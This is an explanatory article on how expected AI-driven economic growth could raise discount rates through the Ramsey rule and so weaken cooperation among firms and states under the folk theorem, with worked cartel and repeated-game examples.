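# How expected economic growth from AI affects the patience of firms and states, and their ability to cooperate

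## What are the Ramsey rule and the folk theorem?

In economics and game theory, patience is the weight that a person, firm or government puts on future gains relative to present ones. Rivals who cannot sign an enforceable contract can often still cooperate if they expect to meet again and care enough about the later meetings. For example, two oil exporters may keep to their quotas because a breach today would cost each of them years of high prices. The folk theorem is game theory's best-known result on how much patience this takes.

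A separate theory, now called the Ramsey rule, links economic growth to patience. The Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey published it in 1928. People who expect to be much richer in ten years will value an extra pound less then than they do now, so the faster the growth they expect, the more steeply they discount future goods. Some economists and forecasters think that artificial intelligence could raise growth far above anything on record. If decision-makers come to believe this, they could give less weight to the future gains from cooperation, and agreements that now hold could fail.

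### Cooperation in a repeated game

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets R (the reward), and if both defect, each gets P (the punishment). If only one defects, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S, and theorists usually add that 2R > T + S, so that the players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

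If T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, a player gets one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does: 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two rational players who meet once therefore both defect and get 1 each, though they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated.

Now let them play round after round with no known last round. (With a known last round both would defect in it, which removes any reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start.) Each player multiplies a payoff one round ahead by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, a payoff two rounds ahead by δ², and so on. Suppose both follow a strategy called grim trigger: cooperate until someone defects, then defect for ever. A player who keeps cooperating gets

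R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A player who defects gets T once and P in every later round:

T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperation holds if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives the critical discount factor, δ*:

δ ≥ δ* = (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is the one-off gain from cheating, and the denominator is that gain plus R − P, the loss in each later round. With the numbers above, δ* = 1/2. At δ = 0.6, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting 4.5. At δ = 0.4, cooperating is worth about 3.3 and defecting about 3.7, so cooperation breaks down.

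S is not in the formula because a player who defects first never receives it, but it does affect whether the threat is believable. Because P exceeds S, a player who expects the other to defect forever does best to carry out the punishment by defecting too. No harsher punishment exists in this game, since any player can get at least P by defecting. No other strategy could therefore keep both players cooperating in every round at a δ below 0.5.

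Economists who study cartels reason in the same way. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2007), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, take n firms that sell the same good at the same unit cost and share the market equally at a high price. If the total profit is π, each firm earns π/n per period. A firm that shaves its price slightly takes the whole market and earns π for one period, after which the others cut their prices to cost and nobody earns anything again. Keeping to the high price is worth (π/n)/(1 − δ), so each firm stays in line if

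δ ≥ δ* = 1 − 1/n.

The minimum discount factor for collusion is 0.5 for two firms, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. With more firms, each has a smaller share of the profit to protect and a larger share to gain by breaking the agreement.

Two extensions of this model bear on growth. First, if firms can respond to a price cut only after m periods, the threshold applies to δ raised to the power m, so two firms that need five periods to react must have a δ of at least about 0.87 instead of 0.5. Second, firms may differ in patience. Ivaldi and colleagues consider two patient firms and one impatient "maverick". An equal split fails because the maverick would undercut, but the patient firms can offer it a larger share. If their δ is 0.8, they each need at least 20% of the market, which leaves up to 60% for the maverick. That is enough to keep it from undercutting if its own δ is at least 0.4. So when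 one firm grows less patient, it gets a larger share before the deal breaks down.

Permanent punishment is a modelling device that suits some markets poorly. When firms cannot see each other's prices, they cannot tell a slump in demand from a rival's secret discount. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that temporary price wars then make more sense than permanent ones.

The folk theorem generalises these examples to games that repeat without end and in which players can see each other's past moves. In these games, any average payoffs that the players could jointly produce can arise in an equilibrium if the players are patient enough and each gets more than it could secure against hostile opponents. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. With three or more players, the proof needs a mild technical condition. The theorem got its name because game theorists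 passed it around by word of mouth before anyone published it.

That covers many outcomes. In the numerical example, each player can secure 1. Patient players can sustain 2 each, but they can also sustain a lopsided arrangement where both cooperate in six rounds out of ten and the same player cooperates alone in the other four, for averages of 2.4 and 1.2. Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are. The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible among patient players, but not whether it is likely, and laboratory subjects do not reliably reach mutual cooperation.

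In the theory, a loss of patience affects cooperation only if it pushes δ below a threshold. A drop from 0.95 to 0.85 does not change the two-player example, but it ends a ten-firm cartel.

### From goods to utility

The payoffs in these games are utilities, meaning numbers for how much the players value each outcome. Real rivals mostly compete over goods such as money, market share or oil. Getting from one to the other requires knowing what an extra unit of goods is worth to someone who already has a given amount, and economists usually assume a utility function of the form

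u(c) = (c^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ),

where c is consumption (when θ = 1, the function becomes the logarithm of c). The utility of one extra unit is then c^(−θ). The parameter θ is the elasticity of marginal utility: when consumption rises by 1%, the value of an extra unit falls by about θ%. If consumption doubles, an extra unit loses half its value when θ = 1 and about 65% of it when θ = 1.5.

The Ramsey rule follows in a few lines. Let consumption grow at a constant continuous rate g, so that c_t = c_0·e^(gt), and let ρ be the yearly rate at which the person discounts future wellbeing as such. Seen from today, an extra unit of goods in year t adds e^(−ρt)·c_t^(−θ) to utility, and an extra unit now adds c_0^(−θ). Dividing the first by the second gives

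e^(−ρt)·(c_t/c_0)^(−θ) = e^(−ρt)·e^(−θgt) = e^(−(ρ + θg)t).

Future goods therefore lose value at the yearly rate

r = ρ + θg.

Here r is the consumption discount rate and ρ the utility discount rate. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) calls the product θg the wealth effect, and writes δ and η for ρ and θ. When people save as much as they want, r also equals the return on safe capital, so economists look for growth expectations in market interest rates.

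With ρ = 1%, θ = 1.5 and g = 2%, r is 4%. Raising g to 30% raises r to 46%. At the lower rate, 100 units of goods due in ten years are worth 67 today, and at the higher rate they are worth 1. If the 30% is a year-on-year rise rather than a continuous rate, the continuous rate is 26% and r is about 40%.

The 30% figure is the usual threshold for "explosive growth", which Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines as world output growing more than 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, require output to exceed 130% of its previous peak, so that a rebound from a disaster does not count. Davidson judged such growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain, although every economist in the survey he consulted thought it 90% likely that average growth per head would stay below 5%. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of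 widespread automation and explosive growth this century at about even, and warned against high confidence in that estimate. Both definitions concern world output, while g in the Ramsey rule is the growth of one actor's consumption, which could be much slower if most of the new output goes into investment or to other people.

In the Ramsey rule, the rate at which people discount future wellbeing, ρ, does not depend on growth, so it is 1% at both growth rates in the worked example. People who expect to be richer care about their future wellbeing as much as before, but they expect an extra unit of goods to add less to it. The folk theorem's discount factor applies to utility, so with yearly rounds and no chance of the game ending, it is e^(−ρ), or about 0.99, whatever the growth rate g.

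Growth affects cooperation through the payoffs. Suppose the players compete each year over a fixed amount of goods that is small next to their total consumption. The utility at stake then shrinks by the factor e^(−θg) every year. Payoffs that shrink at a steady rate give the same sums as constant payoffs with a correspondingly lower discount factor, so one can treat the payoffs as constant and use e^(−r) in place of e^(−ρ). This doesn't work for all stakes. Stakes that grow with the economy shrink more slowly in utility, and some losses, such as deaths in a war, may not shrink at all. Putting growth into ρ would wrongly imply that a boom weakens cooperation over all of these alike.

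A firm does not consume, so growth affects its decisions through its owners and lenders. They want a return of roughly r on their money, plus a premium for risk, so a manager who discounts profits at the cost of capital is already using the discount rate for goods.

All of this treats growth as known in advance. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, in *AGI and the EMH*, flag the same assumption when they calculate that a move from 2% to 30% growth would raise real interest rates from 3% to 31% (they use θ = 1 and ρ = 1%, and their ρ includes the chance of death). Uncertainty lowers the rate, because people who fear lean years want to save. If each year's growth is an independent random draw with variance σ², the rule becomes

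r = ρ + θg − ½θ(θ + 1)σ²,

where g is now the growth rate of expected consumption. For ordinary economies the correction is small: at θ = 1.5 and a standard deviation of two percentage points, it takes less than 0.1 points off r. An AI boom would be another matter, since the main doubt is whether it comes at all. Give it a 50% chance, with g = 30% if it comes and 2% if it does not. Goods due in ten years are then worth about 34% of their face value, the average of 67% and 1%. That corresponds to a rate of 11% a year, well short of the 25% that the Ramsey rule gives for the midpoint growth rate of 16%.

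### What are ρ and θ?

Drupp and colleagues surveyed academics who had published on discounting long-term public projects. About 180 gave figures for ρ, which ranged from 0 to 8%, with a median of 0.5% and a mean of 1.1%. The most common answer was zero. Much of this disagreement is ethical, since many economists, including Ramsey, have held that a government should weigh every generation's wellbeing equally. A chief executive or a cabinet is not choosing on behalf of future generations, and may well have a higher ρ than the respondents recommended for governments.

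For θ the same experts gave a median of 1 and a mean of 1.35, with answers from 0 to 5. Estimates from behaviour are a little higher. *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK* (Groom and Maddison, 2018) combines several methods: how steeply income tax rises with income (assuming governments try to impose equal sacrifices), how household consumption responds to interest rates, how much insurance people buy, and how satisfied richer and poorer people say they are. The pooled estimate is 1.53, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.44 to 1.61. That interval is too narrow, because the pooling weights each estimate by its precision, which puts about 85% of the weight on a single tax-based figure. Without that figure the estimate changes little, to 1.60, but the interval widens to 1.38–1.82. *The marginal utility of income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2008) estimates θ at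 1.26 from happiness surveys in more than 50 countries.

Official practice has tended to use a low elasticity of marginal utility. HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, gives 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5 as plausible values in its *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* and adopts 1.0. In the formula that HM Treasury's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) describes as current, ρ is 0.5% and g is 2%. Another 1% for catastrophic risk brought the total to 3.5%, which the government has since cut to 3%, according to the University of York (2026). Some recent work does not use expert opinion. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) takes both ρ and the elasticity from the measured preferences of almost 80,000 people in 76 countries, on the ground that economists' own attitudes are unrepresentative.

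Economists dispute θ mainly because the same number measures aversion to inequality between people, to unevenness over a lifetime and to risk, and these need not be equal. Groom and Maddison narrowly failed to reject the hypothesis that their methods all measure the same value (p = 0.08). They also cite a 2009 survey by Atkinson and colleagues, in which the median answers were 3 to 5 for risk, 2 to 3 for inequality between people and 8.8 for inequality over time. The Ramsey rule needs the last of these, but the survey put hypothetical questions to a convenience sample, so the magnitudes deserve little weight. Economists also disagree on whether θ should describe how people behave or express how a society ought to value equality. Only the behavioural reading is relevant for predicting what rivals will do.

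At ordinary growth rates the dispute hardly matters. In a boom it matters a great deal, as these values of r show (with ρ = 1% throughout):

| θ | Basis | r at g = 2% | r at g = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | Median expert in Drupp and colleagues | 3.0% | 31% |
| 1.26 | Happiness surveys, Layard and colleagues | 3.5% | 39% |
| 1.53 | Pooled UK estimate, Groom and Maddison | 4.1% | 47% |
| 2.19 | UK insurance data, Groom and Maddison | 5.4% | 67% |

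The gap between the median and mean answers for ρ, by comparison, moves r by 0.6 points at any growth rate.

Even the best of these estimates may not apply in a boom. The tax and happiness studies compare richer and poorer people who have much the same goods available to them. Ten years of growth at g = 30% would multiply consumption by twenty and presumably bring many new goods. Economists assume a constant θ largely for convenience. If new goods made the value of extra consumption fall more slowly, r in a boom would be lower than in the table's right-hand column.

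## How much would explosive growth lower the effective discount factor?

Growth weakens cooperation most when everyone gets richer but the gains from cooperating stay the same in real terms. Suppose two firms each earn an extra $10 million a year by keeping their prices high, and will still earn that much extra when their owners are twenty times as rich. The extra money will matter little to the owners by then, so the threat of losing it does little to deter either firm from undercutting the other now.

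### The longest tolerable lag

In the simplest repeated game, a player who cheats gets the higher payoff for one round before the other side retaliates. Between real rivals, the time from a breach to the response can range from days to years. Call this the detection lag, Δ, and let T, R and P now stand for amounts of goods per year. A player who cheats gets T instead of R for Δ years, then P forever.

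Under the Ramsey rule, a payoff t years ahead has a weight of e^(−(ρ + θg)t). The relationship may also end for reasons outside the game, for instance because a new product wipes out the market that the firms were sharing. If λ, the termination hazard, is the yearly chance of such an end, the relationship survives for t years with probability e^(−λt). The product of the two is e^(−kt), where

k = ρ + θg + λ

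is the effective discount rate.

Added up over all future years, these weights come to 1/k. The first Δ years contribute (1 − e^(−kΔ))/k of this and the later years e^(−kΔ)/k. A party that keeps to the agreement gets R/k in total. A party that cheats gets

T(1 − e^(−kΔ))/k + Pe^(−kΔ)/k.

Multiplying both by k, keeping to the agreement is at least as good if

R ≥ T − (T − P)e^(−kΔ),

which rearranges to

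e^(−kΔ) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = δ*.

The critical discount factor is the same as before, and the effective discount factor e^(−kΔ) now has to reach it. Taking logarithms gives a limit on the lag itself:

Δ ≤ ln(1/δ*)/k.

The right-hand side is the longest tolerable lag. When δ* = 0.5, it is simply the time that a future payoff takes to lose half its weight. In years, with ρ = 1% and no termination hazard, it comes to:

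| θ | g = 2% | g = 10% | g = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 6.3 | 2.2 |
| 1.5 | 17.3 | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 13.9 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

With θ = 1.5, raising growth from 2% to 30% divides the tolerable lag by 11.5. This factor is the same for any δ* because δ* does not affect k. The tolerable lag for a five-firm cartel, which has a δ* of 0.8, would fall from 5.6 years to just under six months.

Lower values of ρ and θ weaken the result only slightly. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) gives two pairs that economists have calibrated for estimating the cost of climate damage: ρ = 0.41% with θ = 1.02, and ρ = 0.20% with θ = 1.24. With these values, the tolerable lag is 26 to 28 years at 2% growth and about two years at 30%.

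Most forecasters expect growth near the left-hand column. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed academic economists, staff at AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the general public about the American economy. The median respondent in every group expected GDP to grow by 2.5% a year. The experts expected growth of around 4% by 2050 if AI systems surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. If consumption grew at that rate, with θ = 1.5, the tolerable lag would be about ten years. So most of the fall in the table depends on growth rates that few economists expect even if AI advances quickly. The same paper cites a 2024 model by Anton Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year. If consumption grew at 18%, the tolerable lag would be under three years, but wages collapse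 in that model unless governments redistribute, so workers' consumption would not grow nearly that fast.

### Why the detection lag decides the outcome

An agreement whose parties notice and answer a breach within a month would survive explosive growth. At a discount rate of k = 46%, which corresponds to 30% growth and θ = 1.5, a month's delay gives an effective discount factor of 0.96. Two firms need only 0.5 to sustain an agreement, and at 0.96 even 26 firms splitting a market equally could sustain one. A two-firm agreement with monthly detection would fail only if the owners' consumption grew about 250-fold in a single year.

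The boom starts to matter when the lag is one year. With that lag, 25 firms could sustain a high price in ordinary times but only two could in the boom, because the discount factor is then 0.63 and three firms need 0.67. Ivaldi and colleagues give the same limits as interest rates. If firms set prices once a year, two can collude at any rate up to 100% and three at any rate up to 50%. The boom's continuously compounded rate of 46% equals 58% a year, which is between those limits.

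The lag includes the time a rival needs to respond, which can be long even when the breach is obvious. Ivaldi and colleagues mention that the US government bought vaccines in bulk to undo collusion among suppliers. Larger, less frequent auctions increase the gain from undercutting and delay the next chance to retaliate. If two suppliers met at one auction every two years, they could collude at 2% growth but not at 30%.

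Quick information also has to be reliable. Members of several recent cartels compared their reported sales every week or month, but could check the reports only about a year later. For such a cartel, the relevant lag may be closer to a year than to a month. Reacting fast to poor information can even undermine collusion, because firms mistake a bad month for cheating and start price wars. Spagnolo, Bigoni and Potters (2018) tested this trade-off in *Frequency of interaction, communication and collusion*, using pairs of laboratory subjects acting as competing firms. The results depended heavily on whether the subjects could talk to each other first.

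### The chance that the relationship ends

The termination hazard λ adds to the growth term, so at θ = 1.5, a 3% yearly chance that the relationship ends lowers the discount factor as much as two percentage points of growth. Ivaldi and colleagues reach the same result when an outside innovator may drive both firms out of the market in any period. The firms act as if their discount factor were multiplied by their chance of surviving.

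They also consider the case where one of the two firms makes a breakthrough and drives out the other. The condition for collusion is the same, and it doesn't depend on the breakthrough's value, because a firm that undercuts its rival today is as likely to make the discovery as one that keeps its prices high. This result would fail if cheating improved a firm's odds of winning, as it might in a race to build more powerful AI.

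Chow and colleagues use 2022 estimates that put the yearly chance of transformative AI at 2% at first, rising to 4% in the 2040s, with a 15% chance that its arrival causes human extinction. The hazard from extinction alone is therefore 0.3% to 0.6% a year. At 2% growth and θ = 1.5, a hazard of 0.6% shortens the tolerable lag from 17 years to 15. Transformative AI could also end the relationship without causing extinction, for example by making the firms' product obsolete. If its arrival always ended the relationship, a λ of 4% would cut the lag to 8.7 years.

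During explosive growth, the same 4% termination hazard would have little effect, raising k from 46% to 50% and shortening the lag from 1.5 years to 1.4. Raising growth from 2% to 30% adds 42 points to the growth term. A termination hazard would need to be about that large to have the same effect on k, which means the relationship would have a one-in-three chance of ending each year. However, the hazard λ reduces the weight on every kind of payoff equally, including payoffs that growth does not affect.

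### A boom that starts later

The table assumes that growth is already at its new rate, but worries about AI usually concern a boom some years ahead. In a simple simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years.

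When the discount rate changes over time, the condition for cooperation can be written in terms of the weight placed on each future year. A cheat gains T − R in each year before detection and loses R − P in each year after it, so cooperation holds if the years after detection carry at least a fraction δ* of the total weight of all future years. At a constant rate, those years carry a fraction e^(−kΔ), as above.

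Suppose growth is 2% for five years and 30% from then on, with θ = 1.5, ρ = 1% and no termination hazard. Without the boom, the weights of all future years add up to 1/0.04 = 25. With it, the first five years still contribute 4.5, but later years contribute only 1.8 instead of 20.5. The total is 6.3, and half of it comes from the first 3.4 years. The tolerable lag today thus falls from about 17 years to about 3.4, even though the boom has not yet made anyone richer. The lag is 5.4 years if the boom is ten years away and 8.7 if it is twenty years away.

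These figures assume that both sides expect the agreement to last through the boom, but it may not. Once growth reaches 30%, the limit on detection time is 1.5 years. If the rivals need two years to detect a breach, they are within today's limit, but the agreement will fail when the boom arrives. Both sides can foresee this, so cooperation unravels from the boom back to the present, as it does in a game with a known last round. In strict game theory, a boom with a known date therefore lowers the limit to 1.5 years immediately.

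That argument works only if the date of the boom is known. Suppose instead that the boom has a 4% chance of starting in any given year, and everyone expects the agreement to collapse when it does. The boom is then equivalent to a 4% termination hazard, and the limit before it starts is 8.7 years. At a 20% yearly chance, the limit would still be 2.9 years, so rivals with a two-year lag could cooperate until the boom started, even though they knew cooperation would then end.

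### A boom that may never come

An uncertain boom has much less effect than a certain one. Take a payoff ten years away, with θ = 1.5, and leave out ρ. At 2% growth its weight is 0.74, and at 30% growth it is 0.01. If the boom has a 20% chance, the weight is the average of the two,

0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.59.

The possibility of a boom has removed a fifth of the weight.

No boom with a 20% chance could remove more than that. Let w₀ be the weight of the payoff without the boom, w₁ its weight with the boom and p the boom's probability. The expected weight is

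w = (1 − p)w₀ + pw₁ ≥ (1 − p)w₀,

because w₁ cannot be negative. So the weight falls by at most the fraction p, however fast the growth and however soon it starts.

As with the 50% chance considered earlier, putting average growth into the Ramsey rule overstates the discounting. Average growth here is 7.6%, which gives a weight of 0.32, a fall of 57%. That is nearly three times the largest possible fall. The error arises because a payoff that is already almost worthless in the boom cannot lose much more value. If growth in the boom were 60%, the correct weight would still be 0.59, but using average growth would give 0.13.

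The limit on the lag holds up for the same reason. The loss that deters a cheat shrinks by at most the fraction p, and the gain from cheating cannot grow. For δ* = 0.5 and an ordinary discount rate k₀, the longest tolerable lag is therefore at least

ln(2 − p)/k₀.

At k₀ = 4%, a 20% chance of a boom leaves at least 14.7 of the original 17.3 years, and a 50% chance leaves at least ten. This holds even if everyone expects cooperation to collapse in the boom, because a collapse with probability p also removes at most a fraction p of the future loss. A possible boom therefore does the same sort of harm as a possible end to the relationship. Likewise, in Chow and colleagues' model, replacing every AI boom with extinction raises the predicted 30-year real interest rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

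Economists first worked through this kind of averaging for climate policy, where costs and benefits can be centuries apart. Martin Weitzman argued for averaging discount factors across possible futures, as above, rather than discount rates, which gives an effective rate that falls over time. Christian Gollier found that a seemingly equivalent method, averaging the growth of money invested today, gives a rate that rises over time. Gollier and Weitzman resolved the conflict in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (2009). They weighted each future by how much an extra unit of consumption is worth in it, which makes the two methods agree. The effective rate then starts at an average of the possible rates and declines towards the lowest of them. In the 20% example, it is 11.4% for payoffs in the near future, 5.2% for payoffs ten years away and 3.7% for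 payoffs thirty years away, and it eventually approaches the 3% of the world without a boom.

In their model, the simple average is exact when θ = 1, because good news about growth then leaves current consumption unchanged. When θ is above 1, people who learn that a boom is coming immediately spend more, which makes an extra unit of consumption today worth less to them. The boom's weight should therefore be a little below its probability, and the bound of p still holds.

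Gollier and Weitzman attribute the declining discount rate to precautionary saving. If nobody knows whether growth will be permanently high or permanently low, the range of possible incomes widens every year, and prudent people save more for the distant future. This effect lowers the discount rate more at longer horizons, whereas independent yearly shocks lower it by the same amount at every horizon.

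An AI boom could also leave some people poorer, and even a small risk of this can make them more patient. Suppose there is a 20% chance of 30% growth, a 10% chance that a person's consumption has halved in ten years, and a 70% chance of the usual 2% growth. With θ = 1.5, an extra unit of consumption is worth 2.8 times as much as today if consumption has halved. The weight on a payoff ten years away is then 0.80, compared with 0.74 without AI, so the prospect of AI makes the person more patient. In *Transformative AI*, a lecture at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) describes a similar tension in the economy as a whole, where investment in AI pushes interest rates up and saving by workers who fear for their jobs pushes them down. Owners of AI firms stand to gain more from a boom than workers do, so the effect on patience could differ between a company and a government answerable to employees.

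### Rivals with different forecasts

So far we have assumed that both sides have the same k. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they disagree about how highly capable AI would affect it, and less because they disagree about how quickly AI will improve. Two rivals could therefore accept the same forecast of AI's abilities and still expect very different growth.

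Firms and states may not know how much growth others expect, and so how patient they are. Maor and Solan (2014), in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, work out when grim trigger still supports full cooperation between players who are unsure of each other's patience. A patient player must then worry that an impatient one will exploit it, and it worries more as its own discount factor falls.

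The payoffs from the earlier example (T = 3, R = 2, P = 1, S = 0) give an idea of the size. Let q be the probability that the other player follows grim trigger, and suppose that the other player otherwise defects from the start. Cooperating pays if

q(2δ − 1)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 − q.

With a one-year lag and 2% growth, δ is 0.96, and a player needs to be only 4% confident that the other will cooperate. At 30% growth, δ is 0.63, still above the critical 0.5, but the player needs to be 58% confident. Explosive growth could therefore end cooperation between two wary rivals even though the folk theorem's condition still holds. In *The critical discount factor as a measure for cartel stability?*, Bruttel reports laboratory evidence that cooperation also depends on how far the discount factor is from the critical value.

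If every major AI release sent growth expectations up or down, rivals might find it harder to keep an agreement than their average patience would suggest. Dal Bó (2007), in *Tacit collusion under interest rate fluctuations*, showed in theory that collusive prices and profits fall when the discount factor becomes more volatile, even if its average stays the same.

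## What if the gains from cooperation grow with the economy?

The limits on detection time so far assume that cooperation yields the same amount of goods every year, but many gains from cooperation grow with the economy. A tariff agreement that adds 1% to a country's income brings twice as many goods once the country is twice as rich, and firms that share a market earn more from a high price as their customers spend more. In a boom, each extra unit of goods is worth less to firms and states, but they stand to gain or lose more units.

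Let γ be the yearly growth, in goods, of T, R and P, so that both the gain from cheating and the later loss grow at this rate. A payoff t years ahead is then larger by a factor of e^(γt), and the effective discount rate becomes

k = ρ + θg − γ + λ.

The rest of the derivation stays the same, so the longest tolerable lag is still ln(1/δ*)/k. If the stakes grow exactly as fast as the players' consumption, then γ = g and

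k = ρ + (θ − 1)g + λ.

Growth now makes the players less patient only if θ is above 1. At θ = 1, the case of logarithmic utility, doubling consumption halves the value of each unit and doubles the number of units at stake, and the two effects cancel. Below 1, growth makes the players more patient. With δ* = 0.5, ρ = 1% and no termination hazard, the longest tolerable lags in years are:

| θ | g = 2% | g = 10% | g = 30% |
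|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| 1 | 69 | 69 | 69 |
| 1.5 | 35 | 11.6 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 23 | 6.3 | 2.2 |

Letting the stakes grow with consumption has the same effect as lowering θ by one. The θ = 2 row therefore matches the θ = 1 row of the earlier table, where the stakes were fixed.

The dispute over θ matters far more when the stakes grow with the economy than when they are fixed. With fixed stakes, raising θ from 1 to 1.5 shortened the tolerable lag in a 30% boom from 2.2 years to 1.5. With growing stakes, the same change shortens it from 69 years to 4.3. If θ is 1, the median answer in the survey by Drupp and colleagues, a boom would do no harm to cooperation over stakes of this kind. If θ is 1.53, Groom and Maddison's pooled estimate, the tolerable lag would be about four years. For growth to do no harm at θ = 1.5, the stakes would have to grow 1.5 times as fast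 as consumption, or 45% a year in a 30% boom.

The termination hazard also matters more when the stakes grow with the economy. It barely mattered in a boom with fixed stakes, but at θ = 1 with growing stakes, a hazard of 4% a year cuts the tolerable lag from 69 years to 14.

### When θ is below 1

At θ = 0.5 and 30% growth, k is −14%. Each year's stakes count for more than the previous year's, so the sum over all future years is infinite. The lag formula compares two finite sums, so it no longer applies, but one can still compare cheating with cooperating over a long, finite period. Suppose a breach goes unnoticed for ten years and δ* is 0.5, so that a cheat gains as much per year before detection as it loses per year afterwards. Because later years count for more, four years of punishment are enough to cancel the ten years of gains. If the relationship lasts long enough, the losses exceed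 the gains however long the lag.

Real relationships end, and no economy grows at 30% a year forever. If relationships end at a rate of 20% a year, k is 6% and the limit is 11.6 years. The estimates of θ from behaviour and from happiness surveys are also above 1.

Even an unlikely boom can make players much more patient. A boom with a 20% chance of happening can reduce the expected weight on a future payoff by at most a fifth, but it can increase that weight without limit. For example, if θ = 0.5 and stakes grow in proportion to consumption, a payoff ten years away has a weight of 1 if growth stays at 2% and about 4 if growth rises to 30%. A 20% chance of the boom then raises the expected weight to about 1.6.

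### The same formula for a firm

To apply this to a firm, one doesn't need to know its owners' θ. The owners' required return already includes θg, so the firm's effective discount rate is its cost of capital minus the growth it expects in the profits at stake, plus the chance that the agreement ends for outside reasons:

k = cost of capital − γ + λ.

With a cost of capital of 10%, profits growing at 6% and no termination hazard, k is 4%, and two firms can tolerate a lag of 17 years. If a boom pushed the cost of capital to 46% and profit growth to 42%, they could still tolerate a lag of 17 years. If profit growth reached only 30% in that boom, the longest tolerable lag would be 4.3 years.

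Investors value a steadily growing income in the same way. A stream of profits is worth 1/k times its current yearly amount, so at a k of 4% it is worth 25 times current profits. Two firms can therefore tolerate a lag, in years, of about 0.7 times that multiple. If the profits at stake grew faster than the cost of capital for ever, the multiple would be infinite, as in the case of θ = 0.5. Profits can grow that fast for several years, but not for ever, since they would eventually exceed the whole economy's output.

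### Growing markets and new entrants

The standard theory of collusion contains the same result. Ivaldi and colleagues take two firms in a market that grows by a fraction γ each period. The firms can hold a high price if

δ ≥ 1/(2(1 + γ)).

Growth of 25% a period lowers the critical discount factor from 0.5 to 0.4, because the profits a firm would lose later are larger than those it can take today. This calculation holds the discount factor δ constant, which suits a single industry that outgrows the rest of the economy. In an economy-wide boom, δ also falls, and the net effect depends on the difference between the two rates, as above.

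Fast growth can also help firms cooperate to limit capacity. When a market is growing quickly, firms keep adding capacity, so if one builds too much, its rivals can retaliate by building more in the next round. In a stagnant market, rivals have few occasions to retaliate this way, and the firm cannot undo its excess capacity.

Some court decisions and European Commission guidelines treat growth as an obstacle to collusion. Ivaldi and colleagues trace this disagreement with the theory to entry, because the theory holds the number of firms fixed but a growing market often attracts new ones. They model an entrant that appears with some probability μ in each period, sells at cost and then leaves. The critical discount factor without growth is then 1/(2 − μ). Combined with the growth formula, this means that a 40% chance of entry in each period cancels growth of 25%, bringing the threshold back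 to 0.5. If instead a third firm joins for good and takes an equal share, the market has to grow by a third every period to compensate. Where patents or other barriers keep new firms out, growth should still favour collusion on balance.

The prospect of entry can prevent collusion before anyone enters. In *Sustaining Collusion in Growing Markets*, Vasconcelos models firms that choose how much to produce in a market whose growth may eventually attract a newcomer. A price war after a breach delays the newcomer's arrival, which benefits the incumbents and so makes the punishment less severe. As a result, collusion before entry can become impossible even when the firms could collude after it. This result depends on how harshly firms can punish each other. In Capuano (2002), firms can use punishments that change over time and are designed to deter breaches both before and after entry. Collusion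 then survives the change in market structure, and faster growth still lowers the critical discount factor.

### A lasting acceleration and a passing boom

Here γ is the growth firms expect from now on, so past growth affects their patience only by changing what they expect. At the peak of a temporary boom, for example, the stakes have just grown a lot, but γ is negative because firms expect a decline.

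Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, model firms in that position. Demand varies randomly and independently from year to year, and firms know its level before they set prices. When demand is high, a firm that undercuts its rivals captures an unusually large market, but the punishment, a loss of average future profits, is no larger than usual. In the strongest years, firms would be tempted to undercut the monopoly price, so they sustain collusion by lowering their price until undercutting is no longer profitable. An earlier version, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), also considers firms that can choose only between the monopoly price and the competitive price. These firms stop colluding when demand is high.

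The size of the effect depends on how patient the firms are. In a market that is temporarily larger than normal, two firms with a one-year lag can hold the full monopoly price as long as this year's profits are no more than δ/(1 − δ) times the normal level, where δ is the discount factor. This limit is about 24 times in ordinary times, when the discount factor is 0.96, but only 1.7 times with the discount factor of 0.63 that comes from fixed stakes and 30% growth. At that lower discount factor, if the market tripled for a year, the firms could sustain only 57% of that year's monopoly profit.

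As evidence, Rotemberg and Saloner cite price wars among American railways in the 1880s and carmakers in the 1950s, both when demand was high. They also examined cement, because the economist Frederic Scherer had cited it as an industry whose cartels broke up in recessions. To their surprise, they found that cement prices tended to fall in booms. These are only a few industries, and prices can fall in a boom for reasons other than cartel discipline.

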